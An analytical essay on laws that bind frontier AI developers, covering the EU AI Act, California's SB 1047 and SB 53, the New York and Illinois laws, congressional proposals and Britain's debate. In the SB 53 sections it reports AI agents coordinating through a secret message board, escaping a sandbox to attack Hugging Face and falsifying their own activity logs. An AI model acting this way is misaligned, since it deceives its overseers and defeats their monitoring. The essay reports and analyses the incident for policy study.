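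This would have given a small laboratory many of the same duties as OpenAI. By October negotiators were discussing lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November, however, France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding duties on models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the Act to regulate uses instead. France and Germany each had a prominent start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Supporters of the Parliament's approach replied that if the Act regulated only uses, smaller firms building on a model would be legally responsible for faults they could not fix.

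Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after about three days of talks. They kept binding duties for developers, in two tiers, and left much of the detail to a code of practice that companies would help to write. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts began to apply in stages.

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model, though most open-weight developers are exempt from these two duties. All four requirements concern transparency more than danger, but they would help a bank or hospital find out whether a fault came from the model it had bought.

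The Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk, posed by the most capable models, that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than the one used for frontier models in the United States, since discrimination on a large enough scale could qualify. Developers of these models must test them (including with red teams), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

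### The code of practice and its enforcement

Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and officials. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Signing is voluntary. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

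Under the safety chapter, developers should examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they describe how harm might occur, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then compare the result with a limit they set in advance, and should release the model only if every risk is below its limit.

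Under the code, each company chooses its own risk limits, as in the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. The code improves on those promises by requiring developers to explain their limits to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge an unreasonably high limit for biological risk, for example. The code also requires outside evaluators, unless the developer cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only in some cases, so the public sees much less than the AI Office does.

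The EU code's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than California's. A developer following the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might well count as a serious breach even though nobody was hurt.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the main Chinese developers refused to sign. Companies that didn't sign the whole code still have to obey the Act if they offer models in Europe.

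Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order companies to reduce risks, withdraw models from the market and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as sifting job applications, have met more resistance. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the EU began enforcing rules it had added after ChatGPT's release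 before much of the system it had designed in 2021.

### California's vetoed bill

American legislators also tried to impose safety duties on developers, beginning in California, where many of the leading companies are based. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, if that computing power cost more than $100 million.

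As California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets out, a developer would have had several duties before it even began training:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control
- write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it
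- take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm"

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm. From 2026 it would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and give the state Attorney General the auditor's full report on request.

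Some opponents exaggerated what the bill demanded. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a common claim was that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The bill originally required "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty, and legislators later weakened this to "reasonable care". Courts apply a similar standard when deciding whether a company was negligent. A developer that took the precautions a careful company would take could therefore have complied even if its model caused harm. But nobody had settled what those precautions were for frontier models, so companies had some reason to fear an expensive dispute after an accident.

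Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might be justified. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

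Newsom's concern about small models is reasonable, but it justifies adding to the bill, not leaving large models without safety duties. A year later, he signed a law that also begins at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. His other objection, that a model's danger depends on how people use it, fits that decision better. If he is right, requiring developers to disclose what they know is easier to justify than requiring them to take reasonable care against every severe misuse. Newsom had also faced political pressure. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight members of Congress from California had written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and that OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill.

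### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten a new bill, SB 53, to follow that approach. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

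California trusts AI companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the technical knowledge, as *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, explains. The state also requires them to disclose evidence, so that officials can check their claims and write better laws later. Ziosi (2026) argues in the report that choices California makes now, such as how much detail to demand, will shape how well this approach works.

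California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, protect their models' weights and manage the dangers of using models internally. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

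Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short report when it releases a new model. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or punish employees who handle such risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

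The law lets companies decide which precautions to take. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. If a company promises biological testing in its framework, it must do as much as it promised, whether that is four weeks or one day. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

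This is still a substantial change from the voluntary commitments of 2023, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. But the penalty is small for these companies. If skipping a promised test saved a company $20 million, a $1 million fine would not be a financial deterrent, even if the company was sure to be caught. The Attorney General could seek a larger total penalty by treating one decision as several violations.

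Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure, because they have to report incidents but the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers. An earlier version of the bill would have counted any company above the compute threshold with $100 million in annual revenue as large, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

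### The first evidence on compliance

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of ignoring its own framework. The group said the framework required extra safeguards for such a model in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety work.

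OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this model could not do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-term independence and relied on indirect tests. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

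The public evidence does not settle who was right, but the dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds a company to its own written commitments. The company has a reason to write vaguely, because a vague promise is harder to break. A rule that ambiguities count against the company would reduce that incentive.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a more serious test. According to Mission Local's account of the independent investigation, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate secretly, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

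The reason lies in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe

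The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than this, so it could have been reportable only if it involved deception. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that this exempted OpenAI's test.

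That conclusion is debatable. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which was arguably deception outside the purpose of the test. The state could reply that the agents were trying to steal the answers to an exercise and had not made a catastrophe materially more likely. Either way, the law did not require a warning about one of the clearest cases of lost control so far, although it was meant to give officials early warning.

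Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI might still have disputed that the attack qualified.

The case for SB 1047's audits is stronger. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the attack, but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed unusual activity more than a month earlier. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal duty to check compliance would have had a better basis for asking about those safeguards. OpenAI's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has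 announced an investigation.

Nobody outside the state government can yet judge overall compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The law keeps incident reports and the quarterly summaries confidential, so officials may have received warnings that the public cannot see. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but the data will be anonymized and combined. A report with no incidents could mean that models were safe, that companies had failed to report, or that the law defined incidents too narrowly.

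### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The original bill required an outside review of each safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law much closer to California's.

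DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the remaining differences. A developer has 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has experience regulating banks' cybersecurity, will supervise developers and can write further rules. Large developers have to pay the office's running costs.

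The shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI report the attack on Hugging Face, since New York uses the same definition of an incident as California. But an office with specialised staff and a reliable budget is more likely to notice problems than an Attorney General who has many other laws to enforce.

Illinois restored the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it very similar to the California and New York laws apart from its audits. Parts of the act take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), whereas California's SB 1047 would have started audits in 2026.

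*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company has followed its own standards. This should expose a company that does not run the tests it promised, but it will do less about one that promised too little. Auditors who have seen several frameworks may still make an unusually weak one harder to defend.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging "patchwork", which is also President Trump's complaint about state laws. DWT considers the laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers will not build a separate model for each state. DWT's view seems more accurate for frontier models, since a company could meet most of the duties in all three states by writing one good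 framework and reporting every incident within 72 hours. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois.

Support for these transparency laws extends beyond people who wanted SB 1047, partly because the laws require less than that bill would have. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

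California has moved back towards outside checks. Two bills from its 2026 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, make it the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a state-recognised system for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm sue the operator. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, the frontier law, so victims of a catastrophe would have a less direct remedy than a child harmed by a chatbot.

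### Bills in Congress

Several of the Californians in Congress who opposed SB 1047 would prefer a national law. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition because federal regulation was better. A federal law would have advantages, since dangers from frontier models can cross state borders and federal agencies have access to secret information about weapons. But this argument is of little help while Congress fails to pass such a law.

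The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a structure similar to that of the state laws. Large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it and send incident reports to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them too.

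The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. This partly answers the objection to the White House accord's auditors, whom companies can choose without official approval. A verifier that gave every client a good report could lose its licence. The department could also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which California cannot do under SB 53. Four of the six sponsors sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the bill.

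Some senators wanted to make government review of advanced models mandatory, but opponents blocked their bill in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the same day six companies signed the White House accord. Review remained voluntary under Trump's June order.

Anthropic, whose models the Commerce Department had forced off the market in June, has proposed a narrower power. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) summarises a Politico report on a confidential draft that the company presented to lawmakers. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Officials could then go before a federal judge and seek an order that blocked the release or stopped people from using the model.

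The draft improves on the department's unexplained order of June 2026 because officials would have to present evidence to an independent judge and the company could respond to it. The draft would also stop other departments from suspending a model under the new system, reducing the chance of conflicting orders.

But the standard is very hard to meet. The government would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with damage above $1 billion. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. If a model gave a few would-be attackers a 1% higher chance of starting an epidemic each year, the expected harm could be enormous, but it would be hard to call any particular attack imminent. The attack on Hugging Face would not have met the standard either.

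Critics complained that Anthropic was deciding how many deaths were acceptable. California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but there they protect the public by defining the risks that a company has to plan for and disclose. In Anthropic's draft they protect the developer, because they define what the government must prove before it can stop a model. The reporting deadline is also weaker than it sounds, because an evaluator who found a danger in the first week of a six-week assessment would not have to report it until three days after the assessment ended.

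The draft would also replace some state requirements on public disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. A national audit system with the power to suspend models could protect the public better than three state disclosure laws, but the public would be less protected if the federal law replaced those laws and then went largely unenforced.

None of these proposals had become law after the November 2026 elections. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act and of mandatory review would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

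## Whether AI companies should be bound by law

People's views on binding rules for AI developers depend on more than how dangerous they think AI is. Someone might expect a catastrophe but doubt that any law would prevent it, while someone else might want companies to report their mistakes even though they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

One can set out the case for binding rules as five premises:

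1. Developers would not bear the full cost of a disaster that their models caused.
2. Competition wears down developers' voluntary restraint.
3. Governments know enough to write useful rules.
4. The benefits of those rules would exceed their costs.
5. A single country or state can usefully act alone.

The first two are reasons to expect that companies won't be cautious enough on their own, and the other three are reasons to expect a law to help. All five are matters of degree. A rule that requires a few days of paperwork can be justified even if several of them are doubtful, but a rule that could keep a model off the market for months is justified only if most of them are clearly true.

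### Who would pay for a disaster

Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets develops a model that could contribute to an attack causing $100 billion of damage. A $50 million precaution would lower the chance of the attack by a tenth of a percentage point. Society would save $100 million on average, twice what the precaution costs. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so it would save at most $20 million on average and would have no financial reason to take the precaution.

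Opponents of new rules reply that courts already make companies pay for the harm they cause, and OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. Liability has an advantage over detailed regulation, because the company that knows the model best chooses the precautions and no official has to predict which ones will work. But liability works least well for the largest harms. A company as rich as Google could pay for far more damage than the company in the example, but victims would still have to prove that its model contributed, which could be impossible if someone consulted three chatbots and a textbook before starting an epidemic.

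In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts strengthen liability by awarding extra damages when a company causes a modest harm through conduct that could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, but a jury would have to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that never happened.

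Compulsory insurance would give companies another reason to be careful, if insurers charged reckless developers more. Lorica finds the idea interesting but doubts that the market would work, because insurers have little historical data for setting prices. Some insurers seem to agree. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain policies.

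The first court judgments will be the best evidence on this premise. If judges hold developers liable for break-ins that nobody ordered, and insurers cover large claims at prices that reflect a developer's precautions, existing law may be enough for harms that companies can afford to compensate. Those cases could not show that existing law is enough for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

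### Can careful companies afford to compete?

In a hypothetical market with two developers, a safety test costs each $50 million. If one company skips the test while its rival waits for results, it takes $300 million of the rival's sales. Each untested model also costs each company $100 million on average, because an accident with one company's model would frighten customers away from both companies. The table shows one company's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

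| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | −50 | −450 |
| Company skips the test | +200 | −200 |

Each company is better off skipping the test, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and lose $200 million each, although they would have lost only $50 million each if both had tested. A law requiring the test would save each company $150 million.

A developer can sincerely ask for regulation of its own industry, as OpenAI may have done when Altman proposed licences in 2023. But a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals might have made the same request, so the request alone does not reveal OpenAI's motive.

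People who favour self-regulation, such as Londono of the Cato Institute, can reply that the example leaves out the customers a company could lose by being careless. If skipping the test cost a company more than $250 million in lost business, testing would be the better choice whatever its rival did. There is little sign that ordinary users leave for this reason. ChatGPT's audience kept growing in the months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Businesses may be choosier, but the loss of a few large ones would not be visible in the total number of users.

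Companies sometimes give up sales for safety. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research centre GovAI, reports that developers offered several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. This is good evidence that competition does not make restraint impossible. It is weaker evidence that restraint will last, because a company loses little by holding back a model that no rival can match. Developers' behaviour after a rival puts an equally capable model on general sale would be a better test.

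On 6 December 2026, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. A developer that adopted a long pause alone would fall behind, so governments would probably have to impose one. Customers and insurers are more likely to persuade developers to do extra testing than to pause.

### Rules written before the evidence is in

The evidence dilemma, in which governments risk acting either too early or too late, is a challenge to the third premise. Ziosi and her co-authors warn that premature rules might entrench ineffective policies.

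Earlier technologies posed the same problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see them, they depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads. Better roads soon reduced the dust, but people built whole towns around the car before they understood its other effects.

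Collingridge worried mainly that a harmful technology would become entrenched, but opponents of early AI laws reasonably worry that rules will too. Once companies have paid to comply with a rule, they may defend it against a better one that would favour newcomers, and legislators seldom return quickly to a subject they think they have settled. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. That counts against a permanent list of required tests, but also against letting developers publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back.

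Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules soon become outdated and can encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about danger. A list of compulsory tests written in 2023 might well have covered questions about pathogens and left out AI agents that escape from a test environment. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting broad principles in the law, leaving the details to a regulator and setting a date for review. That makes the regulator's competence more important. Because Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and information, they recommend building up regulators' capacity urgently.

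Governments know much more about AI than they did in 2023, when Sunak asked how Britain could legislate for something it did not fully understand. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. Being able to test a model does not settle how safe it should be, but a government that employs these specialists can less easily cite ignorance as a reason not to legislate.

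### Do reporting duties escape the dilemma?

California's SB 53 is an attempt to avoid the dilemma by collecting evidence first, and a simple calculation shows the appeal. Suppose that licensing frontier models would cost the public $5 billion a year in delayed products. Officials think there is a 10% chance that unlicensed models would do $40 billion of damage a year, all of which licensing would prevent, and a 90% chance that they would do none. The expected damage is $4 billion a year, less than the cost of licensing, so officials decide against it. If developers' reports showed after a year whether the models were dangerous, officials could require licences only if they were. The expected cost would then fall from $4 billion to $0.5 billion a year, so the reports would be worth up to $3.5 billion a year from the second year onwards.

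The public would still face the original risk during the first year. If the damage were an epidemic, the reports would come too late for its victims. Reporting duties therefore work better against dangers that give some warning, such as a series of small break-ins, than against a danger that first appears as a disaster.

Legislators also have to decide in advance what companies must report, so part of the dilemma remains. A state official considered California's definition of a critical incident too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Requiring companies to report near misses would help, because the requirement would not depend on a death or a billion dollars of damage.

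Officials must also be able to act on the reports they read. If regulators found dangers in those reports and improved rules as a result, that would support the premise that governments know enough. The premise would be weaker if the EU's detailed code needed rewriting every year to remain useful, or if agencies collected reports for years and changed nothing.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of AI regulation vary enormously, mostly because they concern different rules. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring frontier developers to report quarterly. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take their staff about 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. The department had reason to give a low estimate, but even ten times as much per company would be only about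 1% of the $70 million that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost in computing time alone in 2024.

European estimates are much higher and concern high-risk uses. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission, estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for its AI, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller (2021) wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules. His report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, calculated that the draft Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

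Some of the researchers behind the Commission's study replied that Mueller had applied their highest cost rate too widely, since it was meant only for companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. Whoever is right, neither figure is a good estimate for a law on frontier developers. A rule for every employer that uses software to sift job applications could affect many thousands of firms, while SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful.

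Fixed compliance costs fall more heavily on small firms. If a developer needed ten specialists at $300,000 each to write a safety framework and run tests, it would spend $3 million a year. This is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 30% for one that earns $10 million. A revenue threshold therefore addresses most of the concern about start-ups, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model.

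Regulation could cost far more through delay than through paperwork. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to the country's output each year. A rule that postponed all of one year's gain by a month would cost about £3 billion. Most rules would cost less, because people could keep using existing models while a regulator examined a new one. But some losses would be hard to measure in money, such as a medical discovery that came a month later.

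The committee, by contrast, sees the prospect of growth as a reason to bind AI companies by law. It argues that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if businesses and the public trust it, and that the break-ins of 2026 damaged that trust. The argument is plausible, especially for hospitals and banks, though ChatGPT's growth shows that many people will use AI without waiting for a law. Researchers could test the argument by comparing how fast similar businesses adopt AI in countries with and without binding rules.

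The benefits are harder to measure than the costs, because nobody can count the attacks that a rule prevented. For severe dangers, judging this premise will depend on experiments like the biology trials and on records of incidents and near misses. This is another reason to collect such records, even for people who doubt that strict regulation would be worthwhile.

### Who would shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Large developers might secure expensive licensing requirements that keep out newcomers, or weak rules that hardly change what they do. Opponents of regulation raise both possibilities, but the two call for different remedies.

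Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts described several ways companies exert influence, and worried mainly about absent or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some public goals too much over others.

| Channel | What it means | Experts who described it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
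| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to admired people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

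These are the impressions of a small group, and they do not show how much any channel changed a particular law. They still give some reason to doubt the common assumption that a company involved in writing rules must want strict ones.

Evidence since then mostly supports the experts' concern about weak regulation. Lobbying by technology companies weakened California's SB 53, for example. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those backing a political network with more than $100 million to oppose what they considered excessive regulation. Developers do not all agree on regulation, however, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

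Companies can also influence rules less visibly, through technical work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members of a European committee writing AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Ziosi's report on California's law also lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives companies' incident reports. An expert who may later want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. However, these moves do not show that the contributors' advice was biased, and a government needs people who understand the models.

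Regulatory capture is a serious objection to giving officials wide discretion over licences, since a few favourable decisions could be worth billions of dollars, but it is a poor argument for voluntary promises. Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord that Meta then signed, whereas companies that want to weaken a bill must at least persuade legislators who vote in public. Lorica, who thinks laboratories should not write their own rules, also warns about who pays for testing. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments received top grades. He prefers something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long tested how products fail.

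Researchers could measure regulatory capture by comparing companies' private proposals with the final rules and checking whether new developers still entered the market. This would require companies or governments to publish documents they often keep confidential.

### Britain's promise of binding rules

Britain's government promised a law on AI and then decided it might do more harm than good, which makes the country a good test of whether one country can act alone. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's planned laws, contained a vaguer intention to legislate but no bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The *Guardian* reported in February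 2025 that ministers had delayed the plan, partly to stay close to the Trump administration.

That July, Ritchie and colleagues argued for a flexible regulator that would use broad principles to oversee the most advanced AI development. They also acknowledged that Britain has little influence, because it lacks America's direct hold over the leading companies, the EU's large market, and China's economic weight and technological dynamism.

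The break-ins of 2026 revived the question of whether AI companies should be bound by law. In early September, peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

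A month later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer, thought Narayan was overstating the law (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

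A larger weakness in Narayan's argument is that even a perfect ban on training in Britain would not protect British hospitals from a model trained in California. Breese describes a case in which the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the dangers. His plans were mainly defensive and included preparing for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm and repairing government software faster, after two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses. He was also considering changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services, so that officials could learn from near misses.

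The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers, under which officials could inspect developers anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could become subject to these powers if, for example, an energy company used its model.

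Smith objects that Parliament had only about a day to examine the clause, which is a good criticism of the process. Her description also suggests that a country can regulate foreign developers through the services that use their models, without a general law on frontier AI.

The Commons committee thought this was not enough. On 18 November it reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including in powers to obtain access to models, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and the power to stop a release. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee early access to models or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

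Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. He said it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He mainly feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Reynolds thought no country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

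### Would companies leave, or keep their models away?

Reynolds is right that a British law cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model in America. But Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Governments do this with imported cars and medicines. A company also cannot escape such a law by moving its offices, because the law applies to sales in Britain.

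An AI company can refuse to sell its products where a law would bind it. GovAI compared the American, EU and British release dates for 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

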